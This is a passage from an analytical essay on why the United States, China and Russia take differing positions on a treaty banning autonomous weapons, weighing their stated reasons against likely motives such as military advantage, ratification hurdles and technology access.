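Whether a state signs a treaty also depends on what the treaty bans. A ban on weapons that nobody plans to build would remove hardly any military advantage and prevent hardly any harm. Every term in the inequality would be close to zero, so even a small diplomatic gain would make signing worthwhile. China can expect such a gain because most developing countries, whose support it seeks at the United Nations, want a treaty. The United States could have made the same offer and accepted a protocol that banned only the weapons on China's list. It has not done so, which suggests that it objects to binding law as such.

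American institutions may be part of the reason. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which has kept the United States out of many agreements that its own diplomats helped to write. Once ratified, a treaty also gives American courts, journalists and opposition politicians a standard to hold the government to. Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that this makes a binding promise more burdensome for Washington than for Beijing. It would also explain, for reasons unrelated to AI, why American governments of both parties have preferred political declarations.

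China's position better fits a fear of technology controls, which would lead it to guard its access to technology but accept a ban on use. Its 2018 proposal concerned only use, and in its 2025 paper it sought to protect innovation and peaceful uses. Russia and China both say they are defending access to technology for developing countries, although American export controls on chips target both of them.

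### How far to trust the stated reasons

The claim that existing law is sufficient does not fully explain Russia's position. A government whose only concern was to avoid new law could have accepted the November draft, which would mainly codify existing law, but Løvold reports that Russia went on resisting negotiations of any kind. Russia might answer that even codification fixes one interpretation of the law and rules out others, but then its real interest is in keeping the law flexible.

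Statements that embarrass the speaker, such as the Russian diplomat's admission about priorities, deserve more weight. Orders to subordinates, such as Hegseth's memo, do too, although a memo that is expected to become public is written partly for the public. Timing can also matter. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that in March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman insisted that all weapons must remain under human control. He was answering a question about American demands on AI companies, and the principle was a convenient way to criticise a rival.

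Governments can also give a true reason and leave out a more important one, as West Germany may have done when it complained about commercial spying by nuclear inspectors. But if the Trump administration thought a protocol on autonomous weapons would harm American AI companies, it would have no obvious reason to hide this. It complains openly that regulation will damage them, and Dodge and Hochberg note that in 2025 it even withdrew an export control rule, a US security measure, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A similar complaint about the protocol would be popular with the industry. Yet the administration's objections in Geneva have been about commanders, adversaries and existing law. Harm to civilian AI companies is therefore unlikely to be a major reason for its opposition to this particular treaty.

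The same reasoning does not apply to military advantage. A government that refused a treaty because it expected to win an arms race would have good reason not to say so in front of a hundred states that wanted the treaty. American silence on that point in Geneva would therefore be expected whether or not the motive exists. Only internal records, such as the delegation's instructions or the Pentagon's comments on draft texts, could settle the matter.
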